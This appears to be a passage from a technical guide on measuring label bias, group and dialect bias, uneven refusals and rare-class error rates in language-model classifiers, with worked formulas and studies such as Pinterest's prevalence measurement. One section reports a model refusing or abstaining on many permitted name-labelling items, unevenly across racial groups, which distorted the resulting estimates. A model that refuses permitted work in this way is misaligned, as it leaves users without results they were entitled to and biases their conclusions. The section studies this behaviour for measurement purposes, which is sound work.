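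$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, C)\,/\,p(y \mid \varnothing, C)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, C)\,/\,p(y' \mid \varnothing, C)}$$

For example, suppose the model assigns 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no" for an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real text. The ratios are $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$ and $0.4/0.3 \approx 1.33$. Dividing each by their sum, 2.19, gives corrected values of about 0.39 and 0.61. The label flips from "yes" to "no" because the text made "yes" less likely than it was for the empty input.

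With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7. The correction does not change which texts score higher than others, so it cannot help a model that fails to tell the classes apart.

The correction also depends on the empty input being neutral, which is often doubtful. A blank message does not break any rule, so a moderation model might correctly give it a 95% probability of being harmless. The correction would then flag every message with more than a 5% chance of being a violation. In Reif and Schwartz's tests, the correction improved performance little or not at all, and it made label bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models. They suspect that these models rarely saw blank or placeholder inputs in training, so their responses to such inputs are weak evidence of how they treat real ones.

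### Estimating the bias from real inputs

Most later corrections keep the division but replace the empty input with a more realistic one. One variant uses random words from the task's texts. It helps when the prompt contains few examples, but with eight or more it mostly fails on instruction-tuned models. Reif and Schwartz instead used the solved examples already in the prompt. They removed one at a time, asked the model to label it, and averaged the probabilities. With 8 or 16 examples, this method beat the other corrections by a wide margin on both performance and bias, though RSD remained considerable.

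Another approach averages the model's scores over a batch of unlabelled inputs and subtracts that average from each score. Guo and Yuan compared it with the empty-input correction. Three of their five models were diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over several steps. The other two generated text from left to right. Both kinds collapsed to a single label. When the labels were "circle" and "square", nearly every test produced "circle", regardless of the number or order of the examples. Of 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair, the empty-input correction repaired 16. Subtracting the batch average balanced the labels in all 45 and restored good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the shifted scores held no usable information about the input, and for eight of these no correction of this kind worked.

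Unlike those test batches, real batches are usually unbalanced. On a platform where 1% of messages break a rule, the average score is close to that of a typical harmless message. Subtracting that average from each score would put the cut-off in the middle of the harmless messages and flag about half of them.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids this by using a validation sample with equal numbers from each class. The method subtracts each label's average log-probability over that sample from the label's log-probability on every new case. About 100 labelled cases were enough for a stable correction. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models and compared three corrections on two of them. The table shows results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points.

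| Task | Uncorrected accuracy | Empty input | Batch average | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Whether one sentence implies another, three labels | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Humanities questions, four options | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Social science questions, four options | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The model that gained the most from the corrections had a large bias to remove. The instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 86.6% on the reading task and gained only two or three points from any of the corrections. On four-option questions there was little bias, and the empty-input correction made results much worse by introducing some.

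For labels of different lengths, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* takes the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities and divides it by the same quantity for an empty input. In the earlier example, "Business & Finance" scored 0.35 and "Health" 0.20. If an empty input gives them 0.30 and 0.10, the ratios are about 1.2 and 2, so "Health" becomes the predicted label. Across eight datasets and several models, the method's average F1 was 6.9 to 8.8 points (on a scale of 100) higher than that of the next best method. The method did worse than raw probabilities on two simple datasets where the examples in the prompt already covered every label.

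Without the geometric mean, the empty-input correction can make classification much worse. Long labels get tiny probabilities on an empty input, so dividing by those probabilities makes the classifier choose long labels almost every time. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted encyclopaedia entries into categories, F1 was 83 with raw probabilities, 1 with the correction alone and 93 with both the correction and the geometric mean.

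All of these corrections need the probability of every permitted label, which a written answer doesn't provide. Developers who see only written answers can still reverse the options, shuffle the examples and count how often the label changes. They can also compare errors by class on a validation sample, or fine-tune the model if the provider allows it. Reif and Schwartz found that training on 16 labelled examples lowered the RSD, though the BiasScore rose. The decision services launched since September 2026 return scores for each permitted answer, which in principle makes the corrections possible again.

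A correction estimated in one setting also usually works less well in another. Bhatt and Ivanova tested such transfers, counting one as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. About 10% of transfers to a different prompt format succeeded, as did about 10% of transfers to a different model and 22% of transfers to a different dataset. A developer who rewords a prompt or upgrades the model should therefore estimate the correction again.

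There is little evidence about the strongest current models. These correction studies all used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Bhatt and Ivanova found that larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly. More recently, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four fast commercial models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a published collection of hateful and harmless statements. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was at least 95.3% for every model. Neither class can then have an accuracy below 90.6%, which limits the RSD to about 0.05 if the classes count equally. On a clear and familiar task like this one, current models seem to have little of the crude label bias that Reif and Schwartz measured in 2024. However, HateCheck dates from 2021, so the models may have seen it in training. The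 same four models also treated some groups differently from others.

### Changing only the group or the dialect

A platform could compare how often its classifier misses abuse of women and abuse of Muslims, but the posts themselves differ, and one set may simply be harder. Wang and Song removed that difference. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 hateful and 96 not, and filled each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group $g$ they computed the excess error

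$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

where $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model mislabels template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the set of hateful or harmless templates.

Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed roughly 9% of hateful statements about women and 1% of the same statements about the other six groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and much smaller for the other two models. For example, Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you" but labelled the same sentence hateful for every other group.

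The models' explanations suggest a reason for these misses. In 22 of 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, while for at least one other group it cited the group's protected status. Such explanations do not necessarily reveal how a model reached its answer, but the contrast is hard to dismiss because the inputs differ by only one word. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. It did cause one model to miss more hatred of immigrants, whom the definition leaves out.

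The models seemed to raise more false alarms for some groups than for others, but most of the difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. That part of the difference came from slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. An auditor who looked only at the overall rates would have blamed the group names instead of the models' handling of reclaimed slurs.

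Dialect tests change how a message is written rather than the people it mentions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) collected 17,479 tweets in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar, and used a Gemini model to translate them into Standard American English. Six open models then labelled the sentiment of both versions as positive, negative or neutral. Gemma 3 gave the two versions different labels in 15% of pairs, the lowest rate of the six, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 53%.

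The translation might have changed the meaning of some tweets. To check this, the researchers had Gemini translate the standard versions back into African American English. They kept only the pairs for which the model gave the original and back-translated tweets the same label and native speakers had judged the back-translation natural. The label still differed between dialects for 13% to 48% of these pairs. This is good evidence that dialect affects the label, but it does not show which label is wrong.

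*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared models' emotion labels with human labels. GPT-4o-mini missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in African American English as in General American English. Such differences may be larger when a classifier compares items with each other than when it scores them one at a time. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), several gaps in the scores for matched tweets grew when the model compared the two versions in one prompt.

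### Changing the name on a résumé

Hiring tests use the same design, which economists have used on human employers for decades. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real American job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black on one and distinctively White on the other. Fourteen models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

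GPT-3.5, from 2023, returned a yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, a gap similar to those in field experiments with human employers. Every later model either had no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender.

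The average gap understates how often the name mattered. Llama 3.1 8B gave two equally qualified candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out in the average because they went in both directions. Among the later models, Gemma 4 31B had the fewest such pairs, with 547. GPT-5.4-mini therefore had at least 547 as well, although its average gap was close to zero, so an employer who checked only the average would miss them.

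The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. It asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary as either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. Much of this gap came from the wording, because the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic" where the male versions had "decisive". In a test on 300 of the résumés with identical adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but for only one of four acting as a senior expert.

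So models may invite more women to interviews and suggest paying them less. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias. Together, these results give little support to any general claim that language models favour one group in hiring, so an employer has to test the exact model, prompt and decision it plans to use. Testing with matched pairs takes little work, because nobody has to know which candidates deserve an interview.

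### When refusals are uneven

Matched pairs reveal different answers, but a model can also treat groups differently by not answering. Pipal and colleagues studied this by having a model infer people's race from their names, which many social scientists use software to do when measuring, for example, who gets cited or elected. They drew 19,998 voters from North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. The file also contains party and year of birth, so the researchers could compare conclusions based on the model's labels with those based on self-reported race.

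Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared more accurate than pyethnicity, a conventional classifier, because it skipped difficult names. Haiku scored best on the usual measure, correctly classifying about 89.3% of the voters it labelled among the 17,998 who reported one of the four main categories. But it labelled only half of them. It refused outright for about 21% of all sampled voters and chose "Unknown", which the prompt allowed, for 29%. Pyethnicity labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. On the voters that both labelled, pyethnicity was slightly ahead, with 90.0%, and it reached 94.1% on the half it was most confident about.

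It did not skip them evenly:

| Self-reported group | Labelled by Haiku | Right, among those labelled | Right, among the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5% | 93.9% | 30.5% |
| Black | 25.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% |
| Hispanic | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% |
| Asian | 70.6% | 88.9% | 62.8% |

When Haiku labelled a voter Black, it was right 95.8% of the time (its precision), but it identified only 16.8% of the Black voters (its sensitivity). Using its labels to estimate the share of Black voters in the sample would have given 9.7%, when the true figure was 25%.

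The effect on age was less predictable. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Haiku's labels put the difference at about 10.3 years, an error of 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues split this error into two parts:

$$\hat{\Delta} - \Delta = \big[\hat{\Delta} - \hat{\Delta}_{\text{true}}(S)\big] + \big[\hat{\Delta}_{\text{true}}(S) - \Delta\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the real age gap, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the estimate from Haiku's labels, and $\hat{\Delta}_{\text{true}}(S)$ is the gap among the voters $S$ to whom Haiku assigned a race, computed from their true race. The first bracket is the effect of wrong labels, about 1.6 years. The second is the effect of leaving voters out, 4.4 years. The Black voters whom Haiku marked "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so those who remained were younger than Black voters overall.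 Distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, which would make their race easier to guess, but the study could not confirm this.

Measuring how often the classifier labels each group correctly, wrongly or not at all, and then reweighting the results, is a common correction that cannot work here because the unlabelled people differ from the labelled people in the same group. Suppose there are 100 Black voters, half aged 40 and half aged 60, so their average age is 50. If the classifier labels 20 of the younger voters and 5 of the older ones, the average age of the labelled voters is 44. A researcher who knows that the classifier labelled only a quarter of the group can count each labelled voter four times. This restores the group's size to 100 but leaves the average age at 44.

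When Pipal and colleagues used pyethnicity to label the voters Haiku had left out, the error in the age gap shrank to 0.11 years in the other direction, but the error in the party gap grew. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were actually registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Haiku's labels alone understated this gap by 19.1 points, and the combined labels understated it by 26.2. Adding the difficult names brought in more wrong labels, which mixed the groups and made them look more alike. Statistical methods that allow for such mistakes can do much better, as a later section explains.

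Two smaller tests in the same study gave mixed results. Haiku gave a gender for only 8.2% of 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, and it matched the name's majority gender for 85.1% of those. Genderize.io, a conventional service, labelled 79.3% of the names and matched the majority gender for 70.4% of those, but the two were equally accurate on the names that both labelled. In the other test, which covered the race of 300 authors cited in political science journals, Haiku agreed with a human coder on 89.5% of the authors it labelled, compared with 80.3% for a tool based on census surnames. That sample deliberately included many hard cases, and weighting it to represent all cited authors removed the difference.

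These effects come from one state and one small model, so their size should not be generalised. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7% of the same voters, and little of its error came from the people it left out. Still, anyone using a classifier that can abstain should report coverage for each group and check whether abstentions are related to what they want to measure.

### Why correcting label bias does not equalise the groups

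A label-bias correction shifts every score by the same amount, so it does not remove differences between groups. These differences arise when the model gives the same content different scores depending on the people involved.

Suppose a platform's classifier gives each message a score and flags it if the score is above 0. Violations aimed at group A score 3 on average, equally serious violations aimed at group B score 2, and harmless messages about either group score −1. Scores in each case are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The model is biased towards flagging, so a label-bias correction raises the cut-off from 0 to 1. The table shows the error rates before the correction, after it, and when group B keeps the old cut-off.

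| | Missed, group A | Missed, group B | False alarms, group A | False alarms, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Same correction for both | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Separate cut-offs | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The shared correction reduces false alarms from 15.9% to 2.3%, as intended, but it widens the difference between groups in missed violations from about 2 points to nearly 14. If the model had leaned towards leaving messages up, a correction in the other direction could have narrowed that difference. The effect on groups is a by-product of the correction, so the developer has to measure it separately.

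A classifier without label bias can still treat groups unequally. For example, it might miss 20% of violations aimed at group A but wrongly flag no harmless messages about that group, while catching every violation aimed at group B but wrongly flagging 20% of harmless messages about it. If both groups have the same number of violations and the same number of harmless messages, the classifier misses 10% of all violations and wrongly flags 10% of all harmless messages. Accuracy is then 90% for both classes, so the RSD is zero.

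Separate cut-offs for each group, as in the last row of the table, can equalise missed violations. In this example they make false alarms unequal, because the classifier is worse at telling violations from harmless messages about group B. Equalising both rates without losing accuracy on group A would require a classifier that tells violations from harmless messages equally well for both groups. Separate cut-offs also require the platform to know which group each message concerns and to have enough labelled cases from each. This may be feasible when a message names the group, as in HateCheck. A writer's dialect or background is harder to establish, and inferring it from a name would introduce the wrong and missing labels that Pipal and colleagues measured.

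## How are error rates measured when the target class is rare?

In the part of HateCheck that Wang and Song used, hateful templates outnumbered harmless ones by more than three to one, whereas on a platform where 1% of messages break a rule, harmless messages outnumber violations by 99 to one. A test set like HateCheck can reveal a particular weakness in a model, but it can't show how many of the model's flags on the platform will be wrong. Estimating that requires checking a sample of the platform's own messages, and a sample small enough to check contains very few violations.

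### Why a balanced test set misleads

The platform's classifier, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, had a precision of 95% on a balanced test and 15% on real traffic. Accuracy can instead be higher on the original mix of classes than on a balanced one. *LegalBench-BR* (2026) tested Claude Haiku on sorting Brazilian court decisions into five categories. Haiku got 94.5% right on the original mix, in which 78% of the decisions were civil cases, and 65.7% on a mix with 20% from each category. It tended to label other cases as civil, which lowers accuracy only slightly when most cases are civil.

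Sensitivity and specificity often differ between a balanced test set and real traffic, because the balanced set tends to contain easier or harder cases. If they were the same in both, it would be easy to correct for the different proportion of the target class. For example, if a developer builds a test set from half blatant violations and half holiday greetings, the measured sensitivity and specificity will be higher than on real traffic.

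GitHub's secret scanning service searches code for passwords and access keys that developers have left there by mistake, and a language model then tries to filter out the false alarms. *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes an early test in which the model removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed as false, against a target of 65%. A filter that suppressed every alert would have scored 100% on this test. GitHub adds that detection stayed strong but gives no figure, and this set could not have provided one because it contained no real secrets.

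GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a more careful test. The team decided in advance how much recall it was willing to lose, because suppressing an alert about a real credential does more damage than showing a developer a false one. The system cut false positives by 95% within that limit, which GitHub does not publish. The team also kept the test inputs close to real code, where several strings may look like credentials, and found that the model sometimes assessed the wrong string, an error that a test set with one candidate per example would not have revealed.

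However, real traffic lacks reliable labels. A developer may close an alert because the key has been replaced, because the company accepts the risk, or because the alert was blocking other work. None of these reasons means the alert was false, so GitHub recommends manual review for important or ambiguous groups of cases. It also presents the 95% as an offline result that justified a live experiment, not as a forecast of performance in use. Such a filter receives only the strings that an earlier detection step flagged, so even a perfect test of the filter cannot count the secrets that step missed.

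### How many cases a small error rate requires

The validation sample should be drawn at random from real traffic, so that clear and borderline cases appear as often as they do in use. It has to include messages that the classifier did not flag, because these contain all the violations it missed. Checking only the flagged messages gives the classifier's precision but not the number of missed violations.

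Finding missed violations takes a lot of reading. Of the 9,415 messages that the platform's classifier did not flag, 10 were violations. An auditor who reads a random 1,000 of these messages will find about one violation on average, and roughly one time in three will find none. The auditor might then conclude that the classifier misses nothing.

A simple rule guards against this mistake. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ random cases is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

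$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If a classifier makes no errors in 300 cases, the rule supports an upper limit of about 1% on its error rate. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. The auditor who found no violations in 1,000 unflagged messages can only say that at most 0.3% of the unflagged messages are violations. The classifier found 90 violations and could have missed as many as 28, so its sensitivity could be as low as 76%.

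A few errors in the sample raise the requirement considerably. The table shows roughly how many random cases support each limit at 95% confidence.

| Errors found | Cases for a limit of 1% | Cases for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The developer should choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors before looking at the results. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5% meets a limit of 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no errors in 300 cases. If the test allows up to five errors in 1,050 cases, its chance of passing rises to 57%.

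These numbers count only the cases that the error rate covers. To show that the classifier misses at most 1% of violations, the developer must test it on 300 violations and find that it catches them all. At a prevalence of 1%, finding that many takes a random sample of about 30,000 messages, and at 0.1% it takes 300,000. Few organisations will pay people to read 300,000 messages, most of which are harmless. It is cheaper for the developer to sample suspicious messages more often than others, record each message's chance of selection, and correct for it afterwards.

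### From the flagged share to the true share

For many purposes nobody needs to know which messages break the rule, only how many do. The share that the classifier flags is a poor answer. On the example platform it is 5.85%, when the true prevalence is 1%. But the flagged share $p$ has only two sources, the violations that the classifier catches and the harmless messages that it flags by mistake. With $\pi$ for prevalence, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity,

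$$p = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives $p - (1-Sp) = (Se+Sp-1)\,\pi$, and therefore

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the platform, it gives $(0.0585 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.0085/0.85 = 1\%$, the true prevalence.

The correction depends on accurate values for both error rates, but at low prevalence specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Suppose the platform assumes a specificity of 0.95 when it is really 0.94. The classifier then flags 6.84% of messages, and the correction returns about 2.2%, more than twice the true prevalence. If specificity is really 0.96, the classifier flags 4.86% and the correction returns a negative number. If specificity is 0.95 as assumed but sensitivity is really 0.80 instead of 0.90, the correction returns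 0.88%, which is much closer to the true prevalence. The survey-statistics paper *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) calls specificity the limiting factor at low prevalence and therefore treats sensitivity as known in its simulations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 could produce the entire 0.01% figure even if no messages showed such signs. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly, and that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. It did not give the false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.01% is real.

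Corrections can be large even when the class is not especially rare. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) labelled 2,977 incident logs from the British police. In the raw labels, 12.8% of incidents showed evidence of substance misuse. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found reduced the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted reports of security incidents into categories. In one category only 13% of the labels were right, so the correction removed about seven of every eight incidents from the count. The paper warns that the true uncertainty about such categories is greater than its intervals suggest.

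Comparing two groups is easier than measuring one. If the same classifier labels messages from two months, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, the false-positive term largely cancels:

$$p_1 - p_2 = (Se + Sp - 1)(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

The factor in front is Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using J to choose a classifier for comparing how often AI models misbehave. Balanced accuracy, the metric, ranks classifiers in the same order as J. Because J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, the classifier with the higher J can give a less precise estimate when the class is rare. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.9% has a J of 0.70, below the platform's 0.85. Yet at a prevalence of 1%, its corrected estimate has less than half the random error of the platform's, if each classifier's error rates are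 known exactly.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

In practice nobody knows the error rates exactly, and the interval around the estimate has to reflect this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out such an interval for a language model that grades the answers of other models, and it applies to any classifier with two labels. The underlying variance is

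$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of messages with only a machine label, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless messages and violations in the validation sample. The three terms in the brackets account for uncertainty in the flagged share, the specificity and the sensitivity, respectively. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary correct label and one error to the counts behind each error rate, so that a small validation sample without mistakes is not taken as proof that the classifier is perfect.

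Suppose the platform has 10,000 machine labels and a random validation sample of 1,000 messages, of which 990 are harmless and 10 are violations. Before those small adjustments, the formula gives 1%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The share can't be negative, so the interval runs from 0 to 2.7%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Running the classifier on a million more messages would narrow the margin only to 1.6 points.

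Counting the violations among the 1,000 validation messages that people have already labelled gives an estimate of 1% plus or minus 0.6 points. The platform would do better to use that estimate and ignore its classifier. Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which the correction beats human labels alone, assuming that both methods use the same number of human labels and that machine labels are unlimited. For a classifier with 90% sensitivity, their condition requires a specificity above about 99.3% when prevalence is 1%, and above about 99.93% when it is 0.1%.

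Their experiments, on much more common classes, confirm that the corrected interval is reliable but often wide. In simulations with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, intervals from the raw machine labels almost never contained the true value except at a few prevalences, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven models they tried as judges there, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

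The correction works even if prevalence in the validation sample differs from prevalence in the traffic. A developer can therefore include extra violations, as long as the violations are typical of real violations and the harmless messages are typical of real harmless ones. For the example platform, the formula by Lee and colleagues gives a suggested ratio of roughly 11 harmless messages to each violation.

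When the validation sample is a random draw from the same traffic, other methods use the labels more efficiently. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared several. Prediction-powered inference starts from the flagged share in all the traffic and subtracts the average amount by which the classifier overcounts in the validation sample. If the classifier flags 60 validation messages out of 1,000 and people find 11 violations, the overcount is 4.9 points, and 5.85% becomes 0.95%. The most efficient estimator for two labels goes a step further:

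$$\hat{\pi} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

where $a$ is the share of violations among the flagged validation messages and $b$ is their share among the unflagged ones. On the platform, $a$ is 15.4% and $b$ is 0.11%, which again gives 1%.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, using the votes on a tenth of the comparisons as the validation sample. The efficient estimator and two close relatives gave 90% intervals with average widths of 27 to 30 points. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they excluded few possible values. But the judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by J, so a small J widens its intervals. The paper's simulations also didn't test prevalences below 10%.

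Their large-sample formulas can still show roughly what to expect for a rare class. The table gives the 95% margin in percentage points, assuming a prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 90%, unlimited machine labels and a random validation sample of 1,000. These margins are approximate because the sample would contain only about ten violations.

| Method | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
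| Human labels alone | ±0.62 | ±0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.60 | ±0.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.36 | ±0.28 |
| Efficient estimator | ±0.58 | ±0.27 |

At 95% specificity, even the best method barely improves on the human labels, but at 99.9%, all three methods cut the margin of error by about half and the choice among them hardly matters. A team measuring a rare class therefore gains more from reducing false positives than from using a better estimator. The efficient estimator is still a sensible default for a random validation sample.

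### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, that uses most of these ideas. For over a year, the system has estimated daily what share of views went to posts that violate a given policy. A post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as a post with one view. Pinterest uses the labels only for this measurement, never to remove posts.

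Because violations are rare, the system does not draw posts with equal probability. Pinterest's safety models already give each post a risk score $s_j$, and the chance of drawing post $j$, which has $C_j$ views, is proportional to

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j + \epsilon)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ leaves every post some chance of selection, however harmless it looks to the safety models. If $q_i$ is the chance of drawing the post that came up in draw $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

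$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / q_i}{\sum_i C_i / q_i}$$

The views cancel, so each sampled post is weighted by the inverse of its risk score. For example, suppose a sample has 50 posts with a score of 0.5 and 50 with a score of 0.05, and the only violations are ten of the high-score posts. The raw share is 10%. After reweighting, each high-score post counts 2 and each low-score post counts 20, so the estimate is $20/1{,}100$, or 1.8%. This weighting makes the estimate sensitive to labelling mistakes on low-score posts. If the language model wrongly flags one of them, the estimate doubles to 3.6%.

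In three policy areas, this design produced samples with 6 to 11.4 times the share of violations found when sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the interval by 46%. Relying too heavily on the scores can widen the interval. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few low-score posts with enormous weights dominated the result. Outdated scores did less harm, widening the interval in the simulation by up to 63% without biasing the estimate.

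A language model labels the sampled posts, using the image, the text and a policy description that specialists have reviewed. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Before launching a new metric, Pinterest tests the model and prompt on posts that specialists have labelled, and compares its prevalence figures with the majority vote of three human reviewers. In one policy area, recall varied widely by model, from 14 points below a single trained reviewer's, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 4 points above, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority vote of three models had recall 5 points lower than the reviewer's and a false-positive rate 2.7 points lower.

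A false-positive rate cannot be negative, so the reviewer's rate on that test must have been at least 2.7%. If the rate were the same on ordinary traffic, a policy with a prevalence of 0.1% would yield about 27 false positives for every real violation. Presumably the specialists' set contains far more borderline posts than ordinary traffic. That makes it useful for comparing labellers, but error rates measured on it should not be used in the Rogan–Gladen formula. Dobi and colleagues instead have human reviewers check posts drawn in the same way as the main sample, and estimate sensitivity and the false-positive rate from those posts.

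When violations are rare, even a very small false-positive rate can distort measured prevalence. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90% gives a measured prevalence of 0.19%, and slightly more than half of the violations it flags are false. With the same error rates and a true prevalence above about 1%, the measured prevalence would be too low, because missed violations would outnumber false alarms.

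Pinterest nevertheless publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards by default, because correcting with a poorly known false-positive rate adds more noise than it removes bias. The same uncertainty made the platform's interval so wide. Pinterest switches the correction on when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's figures and those from human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect. But applying this rule also requires a good estimate of the false-positive rate. At a measured prevalence of 0.19%, the threshold is 0.019%. By the rule of three, to show that the rate is below this threshold, reviewers would have to check about 16,000 randomly drawn harmless posts without finding one false positive. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their validation budget around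 the harmless posts.

Omitting the correction is easier to defend because Pinterest mainly watches for changes. A constant false-positive rate does not create a false trend, but it makes real ones look smaller. In the example with a measured prevalence of 0.19%, a 10% rise in true prevalence would raise the measured figure by only 4.7%. The system might miss that rise, because the smallest weekly change it can reliably detect is between 5% and 6.5% in three typical configurations with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day.

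A shift in the labelling model's behaviour is harder to deal with. An increase of 0.01 points in the false-positive rate would raise measured prevalence by about 5%, as much as a sizeable real change would. When an alert goes off, Pinterest therefore relabels the same posts and sends the most influential positives to specialists before it accepts the change as real. If the model caused the change, the team re-estimates the error rates, applies the correction and revises the figures for the affected days. Outsiders can't judge how often the correction should be applied, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential.

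### When a monitor reports zero

False positives make a rare problem look more common than it is, but a monitor that misses most cases can make a common problem look rare or even absent. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied such a monitor on an AI assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated the test conversations, each with five to nine customer messages, and human reviewers read the transcripts to find the real defects.

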